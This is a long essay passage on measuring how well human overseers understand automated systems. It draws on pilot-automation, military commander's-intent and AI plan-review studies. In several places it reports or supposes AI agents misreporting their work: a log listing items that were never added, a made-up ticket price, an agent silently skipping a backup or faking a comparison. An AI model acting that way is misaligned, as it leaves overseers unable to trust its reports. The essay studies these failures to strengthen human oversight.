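The pilots also predicted which mode codes would appear during the takeoff. Of the two most important codes, one shows that the autothrottles are in control, and the other shows that the pilot can now move the throttles by hand. Five pilots expected both, 12 expected only one, and three couldn't predict any. Only one of the 20 pilots predicted the whole sequence.

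### Routine skill and hidden gaps

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with most of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, entering altitude limits or setting up a holding pattern. But more than 14 showed deficiencies on each of seven other tasks, including abandoning the takeoff and predicting mode codes. Anyone who had watched these pilots only on an ordinary flight would have thought they understood the system well.

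In one of the seven tasks, the pilots had to imagine that air traffic control told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic while the aircraft was following an automatic approach to the runway. They first had to leave the approach mode, which they could do in three ways. Seven pilots didn't know any of them. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, and in a real near-collision they might have tried the wrong one first.

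The codes that most pilots failed to predict appear on ordinary takeoffs, so unusual conditions were only part of the problem. Simply asking what would come next was enough to reveal this gap. The pilots could fly without this knowledge because they needed it only if they had to stop a takeoff.

Some pilots were surprised by their own answers. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can keep to a few well-practised methods and so avoid the parts of the system they don't understand.

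Experience helped with some questions. Sarter and Woods asked what would happen if the pilot demanded too steep a climb in a mode that holds a fixed rate of climb. The system automatically switches modes to keep a safe speed. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew this, compared with none of the six trainees. If experience made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 84 tries, but Sarter and Woods singled out this task and two others because the groups differed on them.

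Their earlier survey of 135 pilots suggests why experience helped here. Pilots cited this mode change more often than any other as one that had surprised them, so they evidently encounter it in ordinary flying. They rarely have to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, so experience is less likely to teach them about that.

### Explaining a surprise afterwards

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found no benefit from experience. They gave airline pilots short descriptions of flights in which a properly working system had done something unexpected, and asked them to explain why. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. All the pilots explained the takeoff case, and half explained each of the others. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all correct.

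| What the aircraft did | Correct |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent | 21% |

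The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, apparently because it reports the numbers of pilots in the table as percentages.

The captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418, but neither rank nor hours predicted which pilots explained the events correctly. Mauro and colleagues think the difficulty depended on how much of the cause was hidden. The first case is familiar because a pilot flying by hand can also overshoot the beam after a sharp turn. The last two depend on calculations inside the flight management computer that pilots can't see.

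The instructions warned that a case might not apply to the pilot's current aircraft, so some of the wrong answers may concern equipment that the pilot had never used. The pilots also had to explain an event after being told what had gone wrong. Predicting the missed altitude limits would probably have been harder, because they would have had to think of that possibility themselves. However, a pilot who has often seen the system miss such limits might expect it to happen again without knowing why. The scores are therefore a guide to what pilots know about the system, but they don't show how many would have predicted the missed limits.

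### A failure that pilots had to notice first

Sarter and Woods also produced one failure during the flight and asked pilots about the same failure, so they could compare what the pilots knew with what they noticed.

The glideslope is a radio signal that marks the correct angle of descent to the runway. Sarter and Woods cut the signal while the aircraft was following it down, at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars vanished from the main flight display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The only warning flag was on a small standby instrument. Once the pilots realised something was wrong, Sarter and Woods asked them what the consequences were, and whether a failure below 1,500 feet would be different. In that case, the autopilots would disconnect.

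About 54 percent knew the consequences of the failure they had just experienced, and 15 percent knew what would happen lower down. Another 23 percent couldn't answer either question. These percentages fit 13 pilots rather than 20, and Sarter and Woods don't explain the difference. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, even though they were looking at the display from which the symbols had vanished.

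Sarter and Woods didn't time each pilot, and they don't say whether the slow ones were those who couldn't answer. The slow pilots may not have known what the glideslope did for the autopilot, or they may have known but failed to notice an empty patch on the screen. Another problem is that pilots who have just spent minutes working out what went wrong may answer better than they would have before the flight.

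To make this comparison for overseers, a tester could ask about a failure days before a run, among questions about many others, then cause that failure during the run and record how long each overseer takes to notice it. A failure like the glideslope one would be a good choice. For example, if the clinic's agent skipped the backup without recording an error, the only sign in the log would be a missing line.

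### Not looking, or looking without understanding

Sarter later worked with Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens on a study, published in 2007, that recorded where pilots looked. Mumaw (2000) explains in *What's it doing now?* that they wanted to find out whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their instruments poorly or because they don't know enough about how the system behaves. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while the researchers tracked their eyes and recorded what they did. After the flight, the researchers tested the pilots' understanding of the system.

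*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) gives detailed figures for two of the planted events. In the first, air traffic control's instructions left the aircraft in a cruise mode that would not start the descent at the planned point. Pilots had to notice the mode and change it. In the second, the researchers made the display show a false mode, wrong for that part of the flight, for several minutes. They did this three times per pilot, which gave 60 chances in all to spot it.

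| | Chances | Responded | Looked but didn't respond | No look recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise mode that prevented the descent | 20 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| False mode on the display | 60 | 1 | 30 | 29 |

A response means changing the cruise mode in time or, for the false mode, saying that the display was wrong. The last column includes an unknown number of cases in which the eye tracker lost data, at least for the cruise mode.

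A rough estimate from these numbers suggests that most of the failures would have remained even if the pilots had looked more. Four of the 13 pilots with a recorded look at the cruise mode corrected it (assuming that all four had looked). If the other seven had looked and done as well, about two of them would have corrected it too. By the same reasoning, looking at the other 29 false displays would have produced about one more call-out.

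In 31 to 40 percent of real mode changes, depending on the type of change, pilots also failed to look at the mode display within 20 seconds. Many of these changes were probably harmless to miss. But if the planted events are a fair sample, only telling pilots to check the display more often would address the smaller part of the problem.

It is harder to tell what went wrong when pilots looked and did nothing. Their eyes may have rested on the code while they thought about something else. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes a well-known experiment in which nearly half of the people following the action in a video failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Or the pilots may have read the code correctly without knowing what it meant for the flight. With the false modes, some may have noticed the error and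 said nothing.

Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand the cause. That suggests missing knowledge, since a pilot who understood the mode could have worked out the cause by looking at the display again. The researchers concluded that gaps in understanding contributed to the failures, along with displays that made the system's state hard to see. The test after the flight asked how each descent mode behaves, so it could show how much those gaps contributed. But Mumaw and Billman don't report whether the four pilots who corrected the cruise mode did better on it than the other 16.

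Asking the pilots two prediction questions during the cruise could have distinguished between the explanations. The first would be *What will the aircraft do when it reaches the planned descent point?* The second would name the mode: *If the aircraft is in this mode, what will it do at that point?* A pilot who gets only the second question right understands the mode but hasn't noticed that it is active. A pilot who gets both wrong probably doesn't understand the mode. The questions have to come in that order because the second draws attention to the mode.

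The same pair of questions would work during the clinic's self-comparison. Asking *What can you conclude about the new system from this pass?* tests whether the overseer has noticed the repeated database name. The second question, *If the agent had read the same database twice, what could you conclude from a pass?*, tests only whether they understand the comparison.

### Expecting a change before looking for it

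Expectations seem to affect where pilots look. In the 747 study, pilots failed to look in time at 31 percent of the automatic mode changes they had reason to expect and 40 percent of the less expected ones. The gap is modest, but it supports the idea that knowing what is coming helps people know when to check.

Someone who expects a change may also report it without checking. Mumaw and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Björklund and others in which six crews flew 12 simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. The crews were supposed to look at each new mode on the display and then call it out. There were 521 mode changes but only 146 call-outs, and in 114 of those the pilot spoke without looking at the display first. Presumably, these pilots were mostly announcing what they expected to happen. An overseer who knows that the comparison comes after the transfer could likewise report,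 without reading the line in the log, that the comparison has passed.

An expectation reveals an error only if the pilot compares it with what the instruments show. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten very experienced airline pilots about difficult situations and concluded that skilled monitoring consists largely of such comparisons. One of their cases is a false glideslope, which occurs when something on the ground distorts the radio signal and the aircraft follows too steep a path. It looks exactly like a real glideslope on the display, but a pilot who knows the normal rate of descent for that approach can see from other instruments that the aircraft is coming down too fast.

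In another case, a pilot types an air pressure of 30.22 into the altimeter instead of 29.22. The aircraft is then about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows, but 30.22 is an ordinary pressure, so it doesn't look wrong. The pilots who catch the mistake have followed the weather at the destination and already know roughly what the pressure should be. They can write down the expected pressure early in the flight so they don't have to remember it during the descent.

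## Army officers told that their part of the plan is blocked

Sarter and Woods mostly asked pilots what the aircraft would do. Armies care more about what a subordinate should do, because battles rarely go as planned and the person who wrote the plan is often out of reach when it fails. In the 1990s, Woods and Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, gave company commanders something very close to a step-failure question, then compared the commanders' answers with those of the superior whose plan it was.

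### A statement of purpose for when the plan fails

Orders in many Western armies include a short statement of the "commander's intent", which gives the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants. Bernd Horn explains in the opening chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008) that the statement lets subordinates act sensibly when they have no orders, when an unexpected opportunity comes up, or when the original plan no longer applies.

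Suppose a company has orders to hold a hill so that enemy tanks can't use the road below while the rest of the battalion pulls back. If a minefield keeps the company off the hill, a commander who knows about the road can try to block it somewhere else, while one who knows only about the hill can keep trying to reach it or ask for new orders.

People often have to depart from a plan to do the job properly. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) cites an earlier study of technicians who solved problems with the help of an expert system. The correct solution departed from the set procedure in 78 percent of cases. An overseer who stopped every departure would have interrupted most of the successful work.

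Intent statements sometimes contain little about purpose. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) describes an analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein of 35 statements from US Army exercises. Only eight mentioned any goal above the unit's own mission, and more than a third of the content described the plan, which the rest of the orders already covered. Klein thought the higher goals might be missing because no higher units took part in the exercises. Shattuck and Woods found a similar problem in their experiment. Commanders often described the method in such detail that they left only one way to proceed, which doesn't help someone who meets an unforeseen obstacle.

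### Briefing the plan back

Armies also have a routine for checking that subordinates understand their orders. In a backbrief, the subordinate tells the superior how they understand the task and how they mean to carry it out. A confirmation brief is much the same, but takes place as soon as the subordinate has received the orders. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* says that this brief shows the senior commander whether subordinates understand the intent, and exposes gaps in the plan. The equivalent for an overseer would be to explain the clinic plan in their own words before approving it.

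US Army guidance warns against relying on backbriefs alone. According to *Types of Rehearsals*, they are worse at revealing problems than a rehearsal where people physically act out the plan, yet 38 percent of task forces at the army's training centers rehearsed only with backbriefs. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an army manual, gives the same warning in almost the same words, so the two amount to one piece of advice.

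The weakness probably arises because a backbrief follows the plan as it is supposed to go. An officer can describe when the company will reach the hill, by what route and with which weapons, without mentioning the road. Reciting the clinic plan's six steps has the same limitation.

### Four battalions and 32 responses

Shattuck and Woods worked with four active-duty battalions, units of several hundred soldiers that are divided into companies. They gave each battalion commander an order from the next level up. The commander and staff turned it into an order for their own battalion, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote orders for their companies and explained them to the battalion commander.

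An investigator read these orders and prepared two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped the company from completing its mission, but the company could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its mission more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next.

A question about easy success can reveal as much as one about failure. *The clinic's transfer and comparison finish six hours early. What should happen to the freeze?* Someone who thinks the freeze only protects the copying will say the agent can lift it and let the receptionists use the old system until the planned switch. Any appointments they enter there will be missing from the new system, so the agent should keep the freeze on and switch the staff over early.

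The battalion commanders read the reports and said how they expected their company commanders to respond. The company commanders then read the same reports and thought aloud on video while deciding what to do. Each battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether the responses matched the expected ones. The 16 company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 responses.

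| What counts as a match | Matches |
|---|---|
| Every response the battalion commander accepted | 17 (53%) |
| Leaving out three that matched by coincidence | 14 (44%) |
| Also leaving out three in which the action was really different | 11 (34%) |

Shattuck and Woods use the last figure. Treating the 32 responses as independent gives a plausible range of about 20 to 52 percent for the true rate. The real uncertainty is greater, because each officer responded twice, and all four officers in a battalion worked from the same order and were assessed by the same judge. One badly written order could have spoiled eight responses.

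It is also hard to say what a good score would have been. Former battalion commanders watched the videos as neutral observers, but Shattuck and Woods don't report how often these observers agreed with the serving commanders. If two experienced commanders would choose the same response only half the time, 53 percent is about the best any subordinate could do. But a captain from a different battalion who had never seen the order might have matched the key fairly often from general tactical training alone.

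The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months. Those who had served longer showed no visible advantage, although with 16 officers only a strong link would have been noticeable.

All 16 officers had briefed their plans back to their battalion commanders, who could have corrected any misunderstanding they heard. The battalion commanders still rejected 15 of the 32 responses. The briefings may have helped, since there was no group without them for comparison, but they didn't guarantee that both sides would apply the plan's purpose in the same way. Shattuck and Woods suggest that superiors could check understanding by placing their intent in hypothetical situations, much as the situation reports did.

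### Right answers for wrong reasons, and the reverse

Three of the 17 accepted responses were coincidental matches. In these, the company commanders decided to stay where they were, as their battalion commanders wanted, but they had misread the information and their decision didn't come from understanding the intent. Staying put is rather like answering "stop and tell someone" to a question about the clinic plan.

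Shattuck and Woods could identify these cases only because the officers had explained their thinking. A tester who recorded only the chosen action would give those officers full credit. An overseer might similarly say that the transfer should wait for the backup, but only because they believe the agent can't do two jobs at once. That overseer would see no problem with starting the transfer after the backup had failed. A test of purpose therefore has to score the reason as well as the action.

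In the other three discounted responses, the company commanders chose a substantially different action from the one in the key, but the battalion commanders accepted it because the company commanders were "thinking along the right lines". Discounting these responses seems too strict for measuring whether officers understood the purpose, though there is some reason to do it, since neighboring companies have to coordinate their actions and a surprising move can disrupt the others. Counting these three and excluding only the coincidences gives 14 of 32, or 44 percent, which is a better estimate of how often officers understood the purpose.

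Stewart takes this criticism further, arguing that the battalion commanders seem to have judged each response against one expected course of action. Some of the 15 rejected responses may therefore also have been within their intent. Stewart suggests that the method reflects an American habit of treating intent as a guide to a particular solution, while British officers treat it as a boundary within which subordinates can choose. In a survey Stewart describes, 30 officers from each army said what mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80 percent of the British officers chose the higher commander's intent, and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent and roughly 30 percent chose the task.

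If Stewart is right, even 44 percent is too low. To find out by how much, someone would have to rescore the recordings by whether each response served the purpose.

### What the successful officers did

Officers who matched the key began by working out where their own and the enemy's forces were. They referred specifically to the battalion's procedures and its statement of intent, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting. Officers who didn't match the key generally didn't mention the intent. Shattuck and Woods don't say how many officers did each of these things, so we can't tell how well any of these behaviors distinguished the two groups. Mentioning the intent may also have been a sign of general care rather than the cause of a better decision.

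Some of the unsuccessful officers kept to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby had put the larger aim at risk, which looks like a failure to grasp the purpose. Others wouldn't act until they had more information. One ordered a move that the company had no time to complete, but that officer may have understood the purpose and misjudged the time and distance.

A wrong answer is therefore ambiguous too. Suppose an overseer says that the clinic should keep the freeze on while someone fits a new disk. They may have forgotten that the clinic needs to take bookings, or they may believe that fitting a disk takes ten minutes. Asking for the reason would show whether to explain the plan again or only correct their estimate of how long the disk takes to fit.

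A more basic limitation of the experiment is that the situation reports, like any step-failure question, told the officers what had changed, so nobody had to notice it during hours of routine messages. A written report removes most problems of attention but not all of them, since some officers still failed to take in information such as the status of enemy units. Shattuck and Woods didn't test whether the officers with the best answers would also have been the first to notice trouble.

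### Ranking several options instead of matching one

A tester can avoid relying on a single expected action by asking people to rank several. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) tried this with a simulated law-enforcement task. The commander and the subordinates ranked possible courses of action, and the correlation between their rankings measured how similarly they interpreted the intent.

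One common formula for such a correlation is:

agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences in rank) / (*n*³ − *n*)

where *n* is the number of options. A score of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Suppose the clinic's backup fails because the disk is full, and the manager and two overseers rank four responses.

| Response | Manager | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
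| Back up to another disk, then transfer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lift the freeze and try again on Sunday | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Keep the freeze on until someone clears the disk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Transfer without a backup | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with the manager | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A test that accepted only the manager's first choice would pass Overseer B and fail Overseer A. The full rankings show that B would rather transfer with no backup than let the clinic reopen and try again later, so B has badly misunderstood what the clinic cares about. A single ranking of four options is still a crude measure, because someone ordering them at random would score 0.8 or more one time in six.

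Winner and colleagues used the measure to compare two ways of writing an intent statement. One gave subordinates the commander's preferred actions, and the other gave them the values for setting priorities among actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values led to more agreement between commander and subordinates. The results also supported the idea that making values explicit helps subordinates adapt.

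This makes sense, because a list of preferred actions covers only the situations that its writer thought of. "If the disk is full, use the second one" doesn't help when the network fails, while "A lost appointment is worse than a day's delay, but we can't close for two days" helps with almost any failure. But comparing statements doesn't show whether the people who agreed most with the commander adapted better than others who had read the same statement.

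### Putting numbers on a purpose

In *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2026), commanders stated their values as numbers. Two Finnish Air Force commanders wrote intent statements for two simulated air-defense operations and divided a total weight of 1 among keeping their own aircraft safe, destroying enemy aircraft and saving missiles. One set of staff officers planned from the written statements alone. Another set also had the weights and a computer model that used them to rank 2,041 possible courses of action.

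The commanders watched recordings of the simulated operations without knowing how the staff had planned them, and rated each from 1 to 5 on how well it followed their intent. The four operations planned from words alone scored 2, 2, 2 and 3. The four planned with the weights scored 4, 4, 5 and 5.

The difference is large, but it comes from only two commanders, and the computer model may have contributed more to it than the weights did. The commanders also knew the results of the battles, which could have influenced their ratings. But they don't seem to have rewarded destruction alone. One commander gave a 3 to an operation that destroyed 21 enemy aircraft and lost two, and a 5 to one that destroyed 12 and lost none.

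People may describe their own purpose differently on different occasions, which makes it harder to write an answer key. All five methods of setting the same commander's weights ranked saving missiles above destroying enemy aircraft, but when judging the operations, the commander emphasized destroying the enemy and avoiding losses. The weight on keeping aircraft safe in the first operation also ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 depending on the method, although the order of the three priorities stayed the same. Before using the clinic manager's answers to grade overseers, a tester could ask the manager the same questions twice, a week apart, and drop those that get different answers.

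### Training teams with what-if questions

Some officers already use questions like these to teach their intent. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, interviewed company leaders and found that many ran informal what-if sessions in the field. But leaders tended to ask one question after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit their intent. Orvis and colleagues designed a pocket-sized folding card to slow them down. A leader following the card describes a scenario, changes one thing about it, and asks subordinates how they would respond and why.

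In a test of the method, 166 soldiers worked in 49 teams. Each team discussed a tactical scenario and a social one for 45 to 75 minutes. In a sample social scenario, a soldier learns while on leave that a comrade's wife has been flirting with other men, and asks the leader whether to tell the comrade. In one of the what-if questions, the comrade is about to go on leave himself.

Afterwards, 70 percent of the participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent. On five-point scales, they rated their learning at 3.48, their satisfaction at 3.67 and the method's usefulness at 3.73. Subordinates' answers to a questionnaire also matched their leader's significantly more closely than before.

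The improvement is believable but hard to credit to the what-if questions, because no comparison teams spent the hour discussing something else. Many of the teams were also groups of strangers with a randomly chosen leader, so they had almost everything to learn about one another. Orvis and colleagues relied on questionnaires, so they didn't find out whether the teams would have handled a real change of plan any better.

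## What-if questions put to people reviewing AI-written plans

The army leaders who used Orvis and colleagues' card asked what-if questions to start a discussion and didn't grade the answers. A tester would score the answers to find out what each person understands. Researchers have also tried what-if questions on people reviewing AI-written plans, again to make them think rather than to grade them.

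### Measuring understanding and provoking thought

Some programming studies use questions to measure understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people wrote code with or without an AI agent, then answered scored questions about their own code with most of it hidden. Those who had used agents did the first task faster and more accurately, but scored worse on the questions. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that success at a programming task didn't reliably show that people could explain the code or predict its behaviour. It suggests asking them what would happen if particular code were changed or removed, which is close to a step-failure question.

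A what-if question can be used to make reviewers think or to measure their ability. If it is meant to make them think, it succeeds when those who see it make better decisions than those who don't, so it can include a hint and doesn't need a right answer. A question meant to measure ability needs an answer key and must not give the answer away, and it succeeds if the people who answer well also do the job well. A question can serve one purpose without serving the other, just as an eye test measures sight without improving it. For example, a prompt that led every reviewer to the error would be excellent for safety but couldn't distinguish good overseers from bad ones.

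### Four groups and three planted errors

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface elements that make people think before they accept what an AI has produced. A common kind makes people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

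Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people online and gave them five writing tasks. For each task, people saw a source document, a plan and a draft based on that plan. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts beforehand, so everyone reviewed the same ones. People rated how ready the plan and draft were, did what their group required, rated them again and wrote feedback.

| Group | People | Before the final rating |
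|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Said what at least one step took for granted |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumption questions, then the what-if questions |

Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One was for a report on user reviews of a note-taking app. Many reviews complained about unreliable syncing and vanishing reminders, but step 5 was to emphasise the positives, and the draft described a well-received app. Another plan, for a summary of a council meeting, had no step for the follow-up actions that the mayor needed. The third, for a short update to the Anne Frank House on new findings about when Anne Frank died, included unnecessary steps about her resilience and the importance of her diary.

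The assumption question about step 5 offered two answers and a space for people to write their own. One answer was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence, which matters most, and the other was that a balanced view is more persuasive. The what-if question was "What happens if this step fails or changes?", and people typed a few words or "No impact". Nobody scored the answers to either question.

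### Which questions reduced overreliance

Ghosh and colleagues counted people as overreliant when their feedback accepted a plan or draft that contained a planted error. The what-if group did this most often and the assumptions group least often, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The reported effect size implies a gap of roughly 17 to 19 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or very common. No other difference in overreliance was significant, so neither kind of question clearly beat having no questions at all. The test treated each person's three verdicts as independent, which probably makes the result look a little more certain than it is.

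A more careful analysis in the paper's appendix should have settled whether assumption questions work better than no questions, but it seems to contain a mistake. It gives the assumptions group the lowest adjusted accuracy, at 33 percent, compared with 52 percent for no questions and 58 percent for what-if questions. The main results rank these groups in the opposite order. The appendix also shows people doing better on the plans with errors, while the main results show them doing worse. Most likely, the analysis counted wrong verdicts as right ones. Reversing the figures would put the assumptions group at 67 percent and the group with no questions at 48 percent. Even then, the appendix gives two very different p-values for the difference between those two groups, 0.002 and 0.33, so the benefit of assumption questions remains uncertain.

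Some of the assumption questions also contained hints. The option about a balanced view pointed to what was wrong with step 5. For the council meeting, one option for the last step was that action items are not the focus of "executive awareness", which makes the missing step almost explicit.

The what-if questions had no such hints, and their design made two of the three errors hard to find. Nobody could choose a missing step as the most critical one, and few people would have had reason to choose an unnecessary one. The question suited the app reviews better. If step 5, which emphasises positives, fails, the report improves, which is a good sign that the step shouldn't be there. But only people who had picked step 5 were asked what would happen if it failed.

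These results are therefore weak evidence against step-failure questions in which the tester chooses the step. A tester can also probe for a missing step by describing an event instead of a failed step. If the clinic plan had no backup, the tester could ask, *"A week after the switch, the new system loses a day's appointments. How would the clinic recover them?"* An overseer who looks for the answer in the plan might notice that it isn't there.

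### Which questions people liked

People in the four groups reported similar overall workloads (p = 0.39). The combined questions were more mentally demanding than the assumption questions alone (p = 0.01), but people rated the combination more helpful than either kind by itself. The paper's abstract says users found the what-if questions more helpful, but the ratings for the two kinds used alone didn't differ significantly.

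The questions people found most helpful therefore didn't have the lowest rate of overreliance. The combination isn't necessarily a bad choice, since its rate didn't differ significantly from any other group's, but a company shouldn't choose its questions by asking overseers which ones they like.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people, who tried the assumption questions, the what-if questions and no questions while thinking aloud. In this group, six people liked the assumption questions best, four preferred the what-if questions and one preferred no questions. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. An assumption question led this person to return to a step where the AI had apparently assumed it had information that wasn't in the source document. Another participant said that the what-if questions interrupted their thinking.

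Five of the 12 people had started with the draft rather than the plan. Both kinds of question led people to go back to steps and source documents they had skipped, so part of any benefit may come from making people pay attention, as in the nutrition experiments. However, each person reviewed the same two plans three times, so they already knew the material by the time they answered the later questions.

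### What unscored answers leave open

Nobody graded the what-if answers in this experiment, so it can't show whether people who answer well also catch more errors. But 109 people typed what-if answers about each plan and then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback caught the planted errors. If the researchers still have the answers, someone could grade them without seeing the feedback and then compare the grades with the errors caught. That would give 327 pairs for the faulty plans, though the grader would have to account for some people having chosen harder steps than others.

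Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did score understanding in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each of 80 people used one of four interfaces to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. The groups with more informative interfaces understood more and approved fewer harmful actions. These are again group averages, and the extra information could have improved both understanding and decisions without one causing the other.

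The what-if questions had only a weak effect, which is mildly encouraging for a tester who wants to measure people's understanding without changing it. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with groups as small as 50 or 60.

### Letting people edit the plan

Having people work on a plan is a stronger way to make them engage with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the plan before the assistant started. Separately, about half approved or changed each action as the assistant carried out the plan. The four resulting groups ranged from full automation to involvement in both stages.

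Everyone also said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The "trusted" column below covers the people who couldn't edit the plans and so judged the original versions. The last two columns show how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted it | Correct: full automation | Correct: involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
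| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Good | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted 87 percent of the flawed plans and the same share of the good ones, so their detection sensitivity was about zero. The flawed plans were for the riskier tasks, which one might expect people to check more carefully.

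That figure is a little unfair to the participants, because they were asked to predict the outcome but the researchers marked their answers by the quality of the plan. The flawed credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it was reasonable, but that answer was marked wrong. People also got credit for trusting the Japan plan, which usually failed. Marking by outcome would not have improved their results on the currency trades, where 84 percent trusted a plan that never worked.

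The currency plan put both trades into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it made one trade and skipped the other. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit. A simple prediction question, *How many trades will the assistant make?*, would have tested whether people could apply it.

Editing didn't make people's trust more accurate. In all four groups, trust matched the plan's quality about half the time. Some people repaired the currency plan, but others damaged good plans. The alarm plan had the top score of 5 before editing and averaged 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards in the two groups that could edit. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration and lowered people's confidence in the plans. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

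The trip to Japan is the closest of the six to an overseer's problem, because the plan was good but the execution went wrong. The assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who approved every action could have stopped it, but only 22 or 23 percent of them got a correct result. More generally, a third of the 717 runs that started from a top-rated plan still failed.

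### From a writing plan to an agent's plan

Someone reviewing a writing plan, like someone approving the clinic's plan, has to compare the steps with a purpose. Noticing that a plan for writing a summary for the mayor has no step for follow-up actions is much like noticing that a transfer has no backup. But Ghosh and colleagues' participants could judge the plan by the finished draft, while an overseer has to imagine the result.

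Nothing could go wrong after approval in the writing experiment either, because the researchers deliberately kept each draft faithful to its plan. Agents often depart from their plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user reports of agent failures. Of these, 11.5 percent involved a departure from the expected course of execution, and 1.8 percent involved an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan. The true gap could be smaller, because people may not bother to report a bad plan that they fixed before approving it. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it took. The clinic's self-comparison is an error of this kind, and even a careful review of the plan would not reveal it.

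Real plans can also be vaguer than the ones in these experiments, and they change. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning feature for an AI agent in Excel. They limited plans to seven one-sentence steps without technical details, so the plans are easy to read but can't include something like a database's file path. The agent first asks users what they want, and users can then edit the plan. In a study with 24 people, the finished workbooks were about as good with the feature as without it. Edits can make a tester's answer key out of date. If the clinic's manager adds a second comparison after the switch, the right response may change for cases where the first one fails.

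The stakes differ too. A poor report about an app wastes some time, while a lost appointment could harm a patient.

Kumar and colleagues' feature lets users run a plan up to a chosen step, look at the spreadsheet and then continue, which would suit a prediction probe. Before running the first four steps, for example, a user could write down what the sheet should contain after step 4. A mismatch would mean that the user had misunderstood the plan or that the agent had departed from it, and either would be worth knowing before step 5.

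## How well people find errors in the work of AI agents

Writing down what a spreadsheet should contain after step 4 helps only if the user then checks it. Researchers have recently measured how often people notice errors in an AI agent's work, which is what a test of overseers would have to predict. In most of these experiments, people missed about half or more of the errors.

### Three errands at once

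*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Magentic-UI shows the person its plan for approval and then a trace, a record of its actions with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. People could edit the plans and take over the browser. The final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve price comparisons. These figures combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them, so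 they don't measure only how well people found errors.

In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. In the aquarium task, the agent usually couldn't find the price for a child and made one up, which happened in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. A test of understanding probably wouldn't have singled out this participant, who already knew what was wrong.

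### Trusting a result because the steps look reasonable

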